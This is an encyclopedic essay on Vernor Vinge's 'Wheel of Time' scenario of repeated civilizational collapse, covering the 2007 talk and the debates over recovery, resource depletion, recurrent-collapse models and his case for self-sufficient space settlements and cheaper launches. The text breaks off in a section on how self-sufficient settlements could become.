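# Vernor Vinge's "Wheel of Time" scenario of repeated civilizational collapse

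## The 2007 talk and its three futures without a Singularity

The Wheel of Time is a scenario in which disasters bring down technological civilization, the survivors' descendants rebuild it, and the cycle repeats over tens of thousands of years. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, presented it in San Francisco on 15 February 2007, in a talk to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking on time scales of thousands of years. It was one of three futures he sketched in the talk. All three assumed that the Singularity, the event he was best known for predicting, would never happen.

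Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the notes for the talk, defined that event, the Singularity, as the point at which people use technology to create, or become, creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect. He wrote that what lies beyond it is "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm." The science fiction magazine Locus, in its obituary *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), credited him with introducing the concept. But the essay that made it widely known, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), cited earlier sources, including a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann from the 1950s and I. J. Good's idea, from the 1960s, of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines. Relying largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity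 came before 2005 or after 2030.

Stewart Brand (2007), a co-founder of the foundation who questioned Vinge after the talk, wrote a summary that the foundation published under the talk's title. It adds figures and examples missing from Vinge's notes and differs from them on a few points, including how likely Vinge thought the Wheel of Time was.

### Planning for a future he did not expect

In the 2007 notes, Vinge still called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future." He repeated this, with the 1993 dates unchanged, in notes for a talk at a conference on applied artificial intelligence (Vinge, 2010). He was comparing the Singularity only with futures in which no catastrophe happens first, which leaves open how likely a catastrophe is. Brand omits "non-catastrophic" and reports that Vinge called the Singularity the most likely outcome of the next few decades.

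Vinge devoted the evening to futures without a Singularity partly because of his audience. Planners can't work with a future that nobody can imagine, and Vinge conceded that the Singularity makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. The problem had already come up in the same lecture series, when the novelist Bruce Sterling, in *The Singularity* (2004), attacked the idea as an "end-of-history notion." Vinge avoided it by setting the Singularity aside. A plan for the year 2100 is probably worthless if the Singularity comes, whatever the plan contains, but planning more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal if it doesn't. The chance of a Singularity therefore lowers the expected value of long-range planning but doesn't affect which plan is best, because the plans are useful only if the Singularity doesn't happen. Vinge added that a good science fiction writer or scenario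 planner should be considering alternative outcomes anyway.

He imposed two further conditions. Nobody ever invents faster-than-light travel, and the futures under discussion should be ones that humanity might survive. (He broke the second condition almost at once.)

### The Age of Failed Dreams

In the talk, Vinge imagined the Singularity failing because of software. Computers get faster, but people never work out how to write programs that use that speed to produce a mind. He called the early decades of this failure the Age of Failed Dreams.

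The trouble begins when large software projects that try to exploit the growing power of hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until they have to be abandoned. According to Brand, this had already happened at the FBI, at the Internal Revenue Service and in air traffic control. Vinge observed that human flight controllers occasionally cause aircraft to collide, whereas one programming error, with no humans in control, could make a dozen planes collide at once.

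After enough of these failures, customers lose interest in faster machines that no one can use properly. Manufacturers respond by relaxing their schedules for improvement, and this ends Moore's Law, the engineer Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In Vinge's version, the doubling stops before transistors reach the physical limit on their size that people often expect to end it. The doubling was always partly a business decision, and manufacturers no longer have a business reason to continue it.

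Science suffers next. Basic materials research relies on new generations of computers, so it stagnates too. Better chips require that research, which makes the hardware slowdown harder to reverse. Progress lasts longest in simple, highly regular components such as data storage. The world has superb audiovisual entertainment and very large databases, but lacks the software to exploit the databases. Strong AI, a machine with the general intelligence of a person, never arrives, and neither do the inventions that would have depended on it, such as nanotechnology's "general assemblers," which would build almost anything from molecular parts. By then few people are surprised. Vinge pictured elderly nerds in retirement homes in 2040, plaintively asking where the Singularity is.

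Vinge had been working toward this premise for years. In his 1993 essay, he imagined hardware leveling off because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, leaving the world with powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up." A closer precursor is "Legacy Software Forever," one of four scenarios that Vinge (2005) presented to USENIX, an association of computing professionals. In that scenario, hardware growth flattens out either because designers run out of inventiveness or because programmers cannot manage complexity above a certain limit. Vinge offered a mock law for the second case, in which the best possible performance of a software system improves only with the logarithm of the underlying hardware. Each doubling of speed then adds the same amount of usefulness, so exponential progress in chips produces only linear progress in what they can do.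 Enormous projects fail, physics and materials science flounder, and the hardware trend levels out. The 2005 scenario contains most of the 2007 chain of events, but it stops at the new equilibrium, with programmers choosing between digging up old code and writing it again from scratch. Vinge considered what happens to civilization afterward in the Long Now talk.

Vinge thought a slower world would have some comforts. He quoted "Edelson's Law," which holds that the number of important insights people are failing to make grows exponentially, and thought such a world might have time to catch up on them. It might even rewrite a century of bad software cleanly, he said, though he added, "Yeah, right." But the threats from war, environmental damage and scarce resources would remain, with no superhuman intelligence on the way to deal with them. Vinge judged that humanity's chances of surviving the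 century might get worse.

### The chart

To compare possible futures, Vinge drew humanity's past and future as a single curve extending tens of thousands of years in each direction from the present. The chart plots technology against population and has no time axis. According to Brand, it measures technology by the power of the largest single source that people control, and both scales are logarithmic. The curve starts at the lower left with 0.3 kilowatts and fewer than 100,000 people. It passes through the age of steam at one megawatt and a billion people, and reaches the present with plants that generate 13 gigawatts.

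On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios. If one unit is a factor of ten, population growth from 100,000 to a billion covers four units, while growth from a billion to the roughly 6.6 billion alive in 2007 covers only 0.8. Power rises by about 3.5 units over the first stretch and 4.1 over the second. The curve therefore climbs moderately until the steam engine and then turns sharply upward, because the power of the biggest machines has since grown far faster than the population. Vinge pointed out that height on the chart is also related to destructive potential, and he thought an extreme excursion upward or to the right would probably be disastrous.

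The logarithmic scale makes even enormous death tolls look small. Losing a third of humanity moves the curve to the left by log₁₀(3/2), or 0.18 of a unit. Losing 90 percent moves it one unit, about a fifth of the distance it has covered since the beginning. Even a disaster that killed 99 percent would move it only two units, and would leave some 66 million people, hundreds of times as many as at the curve's starting point. Vinge remarked that the Black Death makes "barely a nick" and that humans, in the big picture, "seem a steady sort." Part of that steadiness comes from the logarithm. Part also comes from the vertical measure, since the largest power source on Earth doesn't shrink when people die, as long as somebody keeps one big plant running. Vinge was cautious about the smooth line for a different reason: "maybe we haven't seen the whole story."

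### A Return to MADness and The Golden Age

The bleakest of the three futures is named after mutually assured destruction, or MAD, deterrence in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Environmental stress drives nations back into nuclear confrontation, and one "bad afternoon" they launch their weapons. On the chart, the curve runs back across the top, with population plunging while technology is at its height. In Brand's account, humanity blasts itself back to the Stone Age and then dwindles to extinction. Vinge was skeptical of the best-known claims about nuclear winter, but he thought the effects of a full exchange were very uncertain, and he could name no other threat where human genius was "so explicitly aimed at our own destruction." Vinge (2013) was still worried in *MADness*, his answer when the website Edge asked what people should fear. He picked war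 between great nations as the danger that was both likely within decades and capable of destroying civilization.

Vinge included the Golden Age for balance. In this scenario, population declines peacefully, to around three billion by Brand's figure, and everyone comes to have a high standard of living. Much later, both power and population rise a little. Education and good communications spread a tolerance and practical wisdom that Brand compares with Wikipedia's. Vinge took the outline from the biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted a comfortable end to progress, but Vinge expected thousands of years of useful tidying-up first. He also hoped people would live much longer, since those who expect to be alive in 500 years have a reason to care what happens then.

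### The Wheel of Time

Vinge's third future has two causes: natural disasters, which a dynamic Earth will keep producing whatever people do, and human technology, which can cause terrible destruction of its own. Vinge did not tie the scenario to any particular catastrophe. Good planning might carry a society through a bad century, but the chart covers hundreds of centuries. Sooner or later, he wrote, "even with the best planning, megadisasters happen, and civilization falls (or staggers)."

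In the Wheel of Time scenario, the curve on Vinge's chart forms loops. Each disaster cuts both population and technology, which moves the curve down and to the left, and it climbs again as survivors multiply and relearn. Vinge asked how large the loops would be, in people lost and technology forgotten, and how long each would last. His chart can show only their size, or amplitude, because it has no time axis. A recovery that takes two centuries can trace the same loop as one that takes twenty thousand years.

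He did not answer either question. The speculation he knew of dealt mostly with the first recovery, and besides a novel of his own he cited only two books on it, Harrison Brown's *The Challenge of Man's Future* and Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War*. He said he would like to see better references. "In fact, we know almost nothing about such cycles," he wrote, except that the worst of them could probably kill everyone on Earth. The disasters in the Wheel of Time scenario range from a setback that most of civilization survives to a collapse from which nobody recovers, and at that extreme the scenario overlaps with A Return to MADness. A nuclear war belongs to the Wheel of Time if the survivors' descendants rebuild.

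Brand adds that the enduring heroes of such a world would be archaeologists and "software dumpster divers," people who recover lost tools and techniques from the remains of earlier civilizations. This follows from the Age of Failed Dreams, because if nobody ever learns to write much better software, an old program is about as useful as a new one and easier to find than to write again. In his notes, however, Vinge mentions these figures only when describing his novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, and Brand applies them to the scenario.

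### The novel behind the scenario

Much of the Wheel comes from *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), which is set thousands of years from now in a part of the galaxy called the Slow Zone, where machines never become as intelligent as people and nothing travels faster than light. In *A Finite Future*, the novelist Jo Walton (2011) explains the setting as a product of Vinge's beliefs. Because he expected a Singularity, he had to find a way to rule it out before he could write about ordinary humans in spaceships. He had to rule it out for the talk as well. The talk also uses vocabulary from the novel, whose characters call artificial intelligence, faster-than-light travel and really good life extension the "Failed Dreams," as Walton noted in *A Deepness in the Sky, the Tragical History of Pham Nuwen* (2008).

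In an essay on the book, the computer scientist Alex Groce describes this future's "programmer-archeologists," who search through layers of ancient code for something close to what they need. When a young character proposes to rewrite it all, his teachers reply that he and a thousand equally good programmers would need a century, and that the result would also be a mess, though a different one.

In *A Deepness in the Sky*, civilizations rise and fall all over human space. The Qeng Ho, a culture of interstellar traders, have "culled the golden ages of a hundred civilizations" (*Read Two Chapters From Vernor Vinge's A Deepness in the Sky*, Tor.com, 2023). Their rivals, the Emergents, are "a young culture, crawling back from a bad fall," who recovered by listening to technical knowledge that the traders broadcast. In an interview about the series, Vinge said that "collapse happens a lot in the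 Slow Zone" (*Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens, it will be "very obvious"*, Gizmodo).

The book allows a rough estimate of how long one turn of the Wheel might take. In a post to an online discussion list, the economist Robin Hanson (1999) noted its description of a great meeting that draws ships from 300 star systems. Each voyage lasts between 100 and 1,000 years, and perhaps a third of the civilizations fall during a round trip. If civilizations fall at a constant rate, their average lifetime is about two and a half times the length of the round trip. A round trip takes 200 to 2,000 years, so the average civilization would last about 500 to 5,000 years from its first starflight to its fall.

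Hanson did not trust these numbers. At the growth rates of the 1990s, even a 500-year average would typically let a population multiply a thousandfold before collapse, yet no system in the story holds more than billions of people. He also doubted that nuclear wars, the worst kind in the novel, could destroy civilizations so completely. It was hard to tell which features of the setting Vinge had reasons for and which only made the story easier to write, and Hanson suspected that Vinge "doesn't really believe in these limits." Hanson's suspicion seems right, given what Vinge continued to say about the Singularity.

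In the passage Hanson quotes from the novel, civilizations collapse from internal causes, as each system sooner or later "ossified and politics carried it into a fall." In the 2007 talk, the causes are natural disasters and destructive technology. A fallen world in the novel can relearn from the Qeng Ho traders or wait for new settlers, but in the talk, Earth is the only inhabited world, so survivors have only what they can dig up. Vinge's proposed remedy, self-sufficient settlements in space, would restore some of that outside help.

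### How likely Vinge thought it was

In his notes, Vinge wrote of the Wheel of Time, "I fear this scenario is much more plausible than The Golden Age," and he repeated the judgment near the end. He called the remaining future, A Return to MADness, "very plausible" but never ranked the Wheel against it. Brand, however, reports that Vinge thought the Wheel the most probable of the three. Vinge may well have said so at the talk, but his notes are only compatible with that ranking and don't establish it.

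Neither account places the Wheel above the Singularity. Brand reports that Vinge called the Singularity the most likely outcome of all. In the notes, it is the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, a ranking that does not strictly cover the Wheel, which is made up of catastrophes. Even in Brand's version, the Wheel might still be improbable despite ranking first among the three other futures. Hypothetically, if someone gave the Singularity a 60 percent chance and divided the rest among Vinge's three scenarios, the Wheel could be the most probable of the three with a little over 13 percent.

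## Would civilization keep falling and recovering?

The Wheel of Time scenario requires civilization to collapse repeatedly and people to rebuild it each time. Vinge's argument for repeated collapse depends on the length of time involved. For example, if the risk of a worldwide collapse were a constant 0.1 percent a year, civilization would have a 63 percent chance of collapsing within a thousand years and would almost certainly collapse within ten thousand. Cutting the annual risk to a tenth of that would only delay the collapse.

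The argument fails if the risk keeps shrinking. Suppose the danger is 10 percent in the first century and halves in each century after that. Civilization then has about an 81 percent chance of never falling. The argument therefore depends on the phrase "even with the best planning," which implies that planners can never push the risk close enough to zero. In his notes, Vinge supports this only by observing that nature is dynamic and technology is destructive.

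### Knowing that it can be done

In a 2012 interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge explained why he expected civilization to recover. The interviewer had always imagined that rebuilding would be very difficult, because people had already extracted the easy oil and coal. Vinge answered that "coming back would actually be a very big surprise," meaning that people would be surprised by how well it went.

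His main reason was that survivors of a collapse would know what was possible. Humans had spent tens of thousands of years moving from one bad solution to another, he said, because they lacked that knowledge. Depending on how far they had fallen, survivors might also have detailed records, or even people who remembered the old world.

His other reason was the material left in ruined cities. Miners and builders have already concentrated most of the metals that a new civilization would want, so Vinge expected the ruins to be richer than most of the natural ore fields people have used. The ruins would also contain finished steel beams, which are hard to make from scratch. He was less sure that more advanced equipment would still work.

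Vinge granted that fossil fuels were an exception and that a destroyed ecosphere would also be hard to restore. Even so, he had come to agree with another science fiction writer, David Weber, that human biology would make population recover slowly but technology could recover faster. Weber guessed that if anyone survived, some areas would be at an 1800 to 1900 level of technology within one human lifetime of the crash.

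The two ends of that range differ in their need for coal. Most of the world in 1800 ran on wood, water, wind and muscle, so survivors could get that far without coal. The railways and steelworks of 1900 burned enormous quantities of it. Vinge's exception for fossil fuels therefore applies to the upper half of Weber's guess and to the step from farming to industry, which a recovery has to include.

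Vinge said that even a fairly mild collapse would almost certainly kill both him and his interviewer, and that some disasters could kill everybody. He also found it "entirely plausible that there are disasters that nobody ever climbs out of."

### Fuel and ore

Harrison Brown, a geochemist, thought almost any collapse of industry would be of that kind. In *The Challenge of Man's Future* (1954), which Vinge cited in his notes, Brown wrote that if machine civilization stopped, "it will probably never again come into existence." Early industry could start because people could pick up coal and copper from the surface and find oil by shallow drilling. By the 1950s, mining companies were following seams deep underground and refining very low-grade ores, which required complex machines made by industry. After a collapse, people would need such machines to get the materials for building new ones.

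Brown expected a farming world to follow, much like most of China in his day or Europe in the early eighteenth century. Its energy would come from wood and falling water. Metals would be "practically non-existent," too scarce for widespread electricity, and there would be no antibiotics or vaccines. Population would climb back very slowly to about five billion. On Vinge's chart, this world would sit only about an eighth of a unit to the left of 2007, but some four units or more below it in power. Power would stay low, so the cycle would end with the first collapse.

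Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist whose *On Thermonuclear War* Vinge also cited, was far more hopeful. His best-known table lists how many years the American economy would need to recover from different numbers of deaths, from one year for two million dead to a century for 160 million, most of the population at the time. Wohlstetter (2010) recounts in *Herman Kahn* that Kahn cited the Soviet Union as a precedent. It rebuilt in six years after losing a third of its wealth in the Second World War, when the Germans occupied an area holding 40 percent of its people and industry.

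The US congressional Office of Technology Assessment later reached a similar but more guarded conclusion. In *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), it judged that even a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy "under favorable circumstances." Whether they did would depend on how much survived and whether they could organize themselves. After a smaller attack aimed at American missiles and bombers, the office expected the economy to recover in the long run, though replacing the dead would take decades.

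Kahn and Brown can both be right, because they assume different amounts of damage. Kahn's country still has factories, engineers and foreign countries to trade with. The Soviet Union likewise kept most of its industrial base out of German hands. Brown's survivors have no working industry anywhere, and no one knows how much industry has to survive for Kahn's forecast to apply. The Wheel scenario requires collapses as severe as Brown's, or nearly so, followed by recoveries that Brown thought improbable.

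Vinge's ruins are a good answer to much of Brown's argument, which is about ores in the ground, but they don't replace fossil fuels. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on how to rebuild a civilization, concluded in a 2015 *Aeon* essay that an industrial revolution without coal would be "at a minimum, very difficult." The philosopher William MacAskill was more optimistic. In a note to his book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the chance of recovering from a global catastrophe at 95 percent or more with today's natural resources, and below 90 percent if the easily accessible fossil fuels were gone. These are personal judgments, but they imply that losing those fuels at least doubles the chance of failure. The Wheel also requires many recoveries, and if each had an independent 90 percent chance, the chance of ten in a row would be 35 percent.

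The ruins may not last either. In *fruit picking as an existential risk* (2025), Effective Altruism Forum writer Arepo estimates that much of the metal ever refined would corrode into thinly spread particles within perhaps 500 years. Industrial recycling also loses metal, and would probably make most of any given stock unrecoverable within a couple of centuries. On Weber's timetable, survivors would reach the steel beams long before they rusted away, but after a thousand-year dark age they would find stains in the soil. Vinge treated fast recovery as a result of having ruins to mine, but survivors would also have to recover quickly to reach the metal before it corroded.

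Technology may have changed the problem since Brown's day. A reader commenting on *fruit picking as an existential risk* pointed out that solar electricity now costs less than electricity from coal, so descendants who kept the know-how might not need coal or oil. But making solar panels takes pure silicon and precise machinery, which leads back to the circular problem Brown described. Panels that survive the collapse could help for some decades, but after that people would have to make new ones.

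### Could it go on forever?

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, circulated a paper in 2007, the year of Vinge's talk, that treats "recurrent collapse" as one of four families of human futures. In the published version, Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sided with Vinge on rebuilding. He found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but that would make it permanently impossible to rebuild civilization. (Brown thought he had described one.)

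Bostrom doubted that civilization could keep collapsing and recovering forever. If the cause were an accident that strikes only some civilizations, or a danger that an advanced society has a realistic chance of overcoming, some civilization would eventually get past it and break the pattern. The cause also couldn't be strong enough to kill everyone. An unending cycle therefore needs what he called a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism," something like a thermostat that holds civilization within a narrow range. He thought it more likely that the cycle would end in extinction, in a stable and sustainable civilization, or in the transformation of humans into something "posthuman."

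Destructive technology might be part of such a thermostat. A society that could wreck the world would do so, lose that ability along with its industry, and become dangerous again only once it had rebuilt. This would explain why civilization collapses at about the same level of technology each time. It wouldn't explain why no civilization ever learns to control its weapons, or why no war kills everyone, so it doesn't refute Bostrom's argument against an endless cycle.

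But Vinge never claimed that the cycle was endless. He claimed that it repeats, and Bostrom allows that humanity might spend "many millennia on such an oscillating trajectory." Vinge's premise also narrows one of Bostrom's exits, since a world without a Singularity has lost the quickest route to a posthuman condition. (It isn't closed. Vinge thought the species would probably become "something greater" eventually, even without one.)

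Bostrom's reasoning counts against the longer versions of the Wheel, because a few turns need no special balance but a hundred need something close to his thermostat. According to Brand, Vinge's chart extends 50,000 years ahead. If each turn takes 5,000 years, ten turns fill that span, and humanity has at least even odds of still cycling at the end only if its chance of leaving the cycle is no more than about 7 percent per turn. If each turn takes 500 years, there are a hundred turns and the limit is about 0.7 percent.

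### When the odds get worse

This way of counting turns is a simple Markov chain, a model in which a system moves between states and the probability of each move depends only on its current state. Arepo built a more detailed one in a series of forum posts about catastrophes that leave survivors. In the first post, *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) criticized the vocabulary that longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future, use for such events. Arepo wanted them to ask whether humanity would eventually reach lasting safety, possibly after several collapses, whereas most writers had asked only whether it would recover once.

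*An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) describes a revised version of the simplest model, with seven states. In the first two, civilization is either preindustrial, or industrial but not yet able to destroy itself. Next is a "time of perils," when it has weapons that could set it back but no independent settlements elsewhere. In the fourth state civilization has spread to several planets, and in the fifth it has reached other stars and counts as safe. The sixth is extinction. Arepo added the seventh to separate the present time of perils from all later ones. A rebuilt civilization would have to survive its own version of the Cuban missile crisis with almost no fossil fuels, but it would have an older civilization's technology and at least one cataclysm to learn from.

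Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that in each turn of the cycle humanity has a 10 percent chance of extinction, a 20 percent chance of reaching lasting safety, and a 70 percent chance of falling and rebuilding. Humanity then has a 30 percent chance of leaving the cycle each turn, so the chance that it eventually reaches safety is 0.2/0.3, or 2/3. The chance that it is still in the cycle after ten turns is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent.

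If the chance of safety instead halves with each turn, to 10 percent, then 5, and so on, while the chance of extinction stays at 10 percent, the chance of eventual safety falls to about 32 percent. Nearly all of that comes from the first three turns. The chance of still cycling after ten turns rises to about 22 percent, because safety becomes less likely while extinction becomes no more likely. Someone who agrees with Brown that resources are dwindling, but not that a second industrial age is impossible, therefore has more reason than Vinge did to expect a long series of collapses.

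Arepo's 2025 essay argues that the odds worsen because each civilization uses up the resources that are easiest to get, so the next one develops more slowly and spends longer in its time of perils. If the yearly risk of collapse is r and the time of perils lasts N years, the chance of getting through it is (1 − r)^N. Arepo's most hopeful case assumes a risk of 0.1 percent a year and a time of perils lasting 120 years, 80 of which the present civilization has already survived since 1945. Its chance of surviving the remaining 40 is 96 percent. The next civilization's chance of getting through is 84 percent if scarcity makes its time of perils 1.4 times as long, 62 percent if 4 times as long, and 15 percent if 16 times as long.

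Even with resources as good as the first's, a second civilization would have to get through all 120 years, and its chance would be 89 percent. In the mildest case, then, starting over, not scarcity, accounts for more than half of the drop from 96 to 84 percent. Depletion is the main problem only at the larger factors, and Arepo concedes that the factor is extremely hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude. The length of the passage is no more certain, since Arepo got the remaining 40 years by doubling Elon Musk's estimate of the time needed to develop a Mars colony.

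Readers raised other objections. One observed that running out of easy resources makes it harder to rebuild, but that a society that has rebuilt might be fine from then on. Another suggested that a society short of nonrenewable resources would have to live more sustainably, which might lower its yearly risk. Arepo also considered a suggestion from the researchers Luisa Rodriguez and Carl Shulman that abandoned materials could make things as easy for later civilizations as they were for this one. He answered that these materials can't outweigh difficulties that multiply with every collapse, but this assumes that the difficulties do multiply, which is the point in dispute.

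Michael Wiebe raised a more general objection in 2020, in a comment on *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*. Wiebe expected any such model's estimates to follow almost entirely from its assumptions, and thought a toy model useful mainly for framing the issue. That seems right about the percentages, but the models are still useful for identifying where people disagree. Brown and Arepo expect each cycle to be harder than the last because the resources are poorer, while Vinge expected survivors to do better than their ancestors because they would know more.

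### What earlier collapses can show

Archaeologists have some evidence that societies get better at recovering from downturns. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Philip Riris and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates to reconstruct the rise and fall of populations in sixteen regions over 30,000 years, on the principle that more people leave more datable remains. Populations that had suffered frequent downturns were better at resisting and recovering from later ones. Farming and herding societies fell into downturns more readily than others, but were also more resilient overall.

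This partly favors Vinge's side. Only populations that survived their early downturns could go through later ones, so some of the pattern may reflect which groups lasted rather than what they learned. A turn of the Wheel also requires survivors to regain technology, but the study measures population, which can recover without it. Brown's farming world of five billion people, for example, would look like a complete recovery in the radiocarbon record.

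Historians also have no worldwide collapse to study. Bostrom reviews two well-known explanations of past collapses. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies keep adding bureaucracy and infrastructure until the extra complexity is no longer worthwhile, while Jared Diamond emphasizes environmental damage such as deforestation and ruined soil. Either process could happen repeatedly. But Bostrom points out that every collapse so far has been local, and that other advanced societies have carried on where the failed ones left off. Neighbors kept the crops, tools and books, and they could trade with the survivors or move into the empty land. After a global collapse, there would be no neighbors to do this, so the speed of past regional recoveries is probably closer to the maximum for a global recovery than to the average.

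In GCRI's *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe* (2013), Timothy Maher and Seth Baum nevertheless recommended studying local catastrophes, along with premodern humans and present-day subsistence farmers, because researchers had so neglected what happens to survivors. Such cases can show how small groups stay alive and rebuild a food supply, but they are less useful for understanding how people restart industry. Prehistoric farmers who lost half their people could still sow the same grain with the same tools, whereas an industrial society depends on parts and fuel from all over the world. Late in his career, Brown suggested in *The Next Eighty Years* that industrial society might be far more vulnerable, and far less resilient, than he and his colleagues had assumed.

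## Vinge's remedy: independent settlements and fewer single points of failure

In the second half of the talk, Vinge discussed what people could do about dangers they don't understand. Nobody knows how risky nuclear deterrence really is, which disasters are hardest to recover from, or how soon technology will let one irritable person kill everybody. Scenario planning helps a little. Broad experience would help much more, but Vinge called humanity's experience "perilously narrow" because we have only one experiment to observe.

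His comparison came from medicine. People can't work out from their own bodies how dangerous a diet is, and their parents may not be much help either. A study like the Framingham Heart Study does help. In 1948, researchers in Framingham, Massachusetts, began enrolling about 5,200 adults, whom they examined every two years to see who developed heart disease. Comparing the sick with the healthy showed that smoking, high blood pressure and high cholesterol raise the risk, which doctors could never have learned from a single patient.

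A single civilization's history provides little evidence about its risk of collapse. Suppose a civilization has had weapons that could destroy it for 80 years and has not collapsed. At the 95 percent confidence level, that record rules out only yearly risks above about 3.7 percent. A hundred similar civilizations with the same record would lower the limit to about 0.04 percent, and if a few had collapsed, the others could study why. The single record is also biased, because nobody would be left to keep it after a bad enough outcome.

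In the Golden Age, people could try gentle experiments one after another, with different population sizes or longer lives. But Vinge saw no way to guarantee that humanity would reach a Golden Age, or that the experiments wouldn't end civilization. He wanted many experiments running at once, in self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. He credited the physicists Stephen Hawking and Freeman Dyson and the astronomer Martin Rees with reviving the idea. Eventually, he thought, hundreds or thousands of settlements, each with its own history, could share their experience across the centuries, using radio equipment no better than that of the 1980s.

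Settlements would also keep people alive. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) presents the strongest form of this argument, that one self-sufficient colony on the Moon or Mars could act as a "lifeboat" and repopulate Earth after any disaster there. Even a smaller rescue would matter in the Wheel of Time scenario, because settlements could help Earth rebuild after a collapse.

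The survival argument is the stronger of the two, because settlements would be harder to study than the people of Framingham were. Those people had similar bodies, and most of their illnesses appeared within decades. Settlements would differ in gravity, size and wealth, and a study of why civilizations fall might take a thousand years to produce a result.

### The objections Vinge expected

Vinge listed several objections and answered them briefly. One was that looking for safety in space would distract people from cleaning up Earth. He suspected that this view was "beyond logical debate," and in 2008 he added that anyone willing to bet human survival on a kindly Mother Earth was ignoring twentieth-century science. That is a fair reply to people who think Earth is safe, but it doesn't answer those who think the same money would buy more safety on Earth.

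Vinge took more seriously the objection that a real space program would be dangerous in the short term, since cheap access to space comes very close to a weapon of mass destruction. In his 2012 interview with Lightspeed, he explained that the danger is kinetic energy. An object in low orbit moves at about 7.8 kilometers a second, so each kilogram carries some 30 megajoules, roughly seven times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. But matching the Hiroshima bomb would take about 2,000 tonnes at that speed, ignoring losses in the atmosphere. Asteroids are a bigger worry, and Vinge expected governments to set rules for the space between Earth and the Moon and to watch closely anyone who steered an asteroid into it. He considered the risk relatively mild and worth taking for long-term safety.

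Other critics say that nowhere else in the solar system could support a civilization and that the stars are too far away. Vinge answered that asteroid-belt civilizations might become richer than any on Earth, and that the stars are not too far for people who think in tens of thousands of years. At a thousandth of the speed of light, a ship would need about 4,200 years to reach the nearest one, less than a tenth of the future on his chart. But a ship that kept its passengers alive for 4,200 years would already be a self-sufficient settlement, so the reply assumes that people have solved the hardest part. (To the objection that someone else might already be using the real estate, he simply answered "True.")

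*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) raises a problem missing from Vinge's list. Civilizations that wait years for each other's replies would drift apart in ideology and technology, and could end up at war. The paper rates this danger above the astronomical ones that dispersal guards against, because astronomers can predict those. Vinge's plan needs some drift, though, because settlements that all stayed alike would have little to teach one another.

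### The price of reaching orbit

Vinge thought the main obstacle to settling space was the cost of launch. In 2007 it cost $5,000 to $10,000 to put a kilogram into low Earth orbit, about the same as in 1980. At that price, he wrote, talk of humans in space was a "doubly gold-plated sham." Missions could carry very little, and their cargo had to be so light and reliable that it was very expensive too. He urged people to reject any big human spaceflight program that didn't first aim to make launches at least ten times cheaper.

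Vinge suggested prizes like the X Prize, a $10 million award for private spaceflight, and guaranteed purchases, in which a government or large corporation promises to buy a set tonnage of launches each year at a stated price. He also wanted NASA to return to basic research, in the spirit of its predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. An arms race would also work, and Vinge feared it was the most likely route, but he strongly advised against it.

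His target is roughly $750 to $1,500 per kilogram in 2024 dollars. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, used data from more than 4,400 launches to calculate an average cost of $3,868 per kilogram in 2025, two to four times cheaper than in Vinge's day. Their central forecast is $1,600 by 2030 and $300 by 2040, which would meet his target in the first half of the 2030s. The forecast depends on how quickly costs fall as the industry launches more. Since 1960, costs have fallen about 21 percent with each doubling of the total mass launched, and at that rate the target is four to seven doublings away. At the 44 percent rate seen since the Cold War, it is two or three doublings away.

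One of Vinge's methods, the guaranteed purchase, seems to have worked. Terzi and Nicoli link the faster decline after 2010 to SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which grew out of a NASA program that paid private companies to develop cargo service to the International Space Station. NASA then bought the flights, which was much closer to a guaranteed purchase than to a prize.

Customers have gained less than the averages suggest. Rao (2026) estimates in *Prices and Competition in Vertically Integrated Launch Markets* that SpaceX's growing experience should have cut the cost of a Falcon 9 launch by about 70 percent between 2012 and 2026, yet the advertised price fell by less than 6 percent after inflation. SpaceX uses about three-fifths of Falcon 9 flights for its own Starlink satellites. In Rao's model, such a company won't sell a launch for less than it could earn by using the rocket itself, so it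 keeps the savings. *Space Postman and ATLAS* (2026) gives a 2026 price of about $7,000 per kilogram for small payloads that share a rocket. Without adjusting for inflation, that is in the middle of the range Vinge complained about.

The next big drop in launch prices depends largely on Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, designed to be fully reusable. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), a proposal for computing in orbit, treats $200 per kilogram or less as plausible by the mid-2030s if Starship flies and is reused often enough. Launch companies were less optimistic in September 2026. *The Era of Cheap, Price-Per-Kilo Launch is Over, Launchers Say* (Russell, 2026) reported that they wanted a new pricing model as SpaceX wound down the Falcon 9.

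### How far away independence is

Cheap launches would get people into space, but a settlement that needs regular deliveries from Earth would collapse if civilization there did. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), the physicist Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked through what independence would take. In the case he examined most closely, a town of 1,000 people needs about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per resident each year to replace what wears out and to grow by 1 percent.

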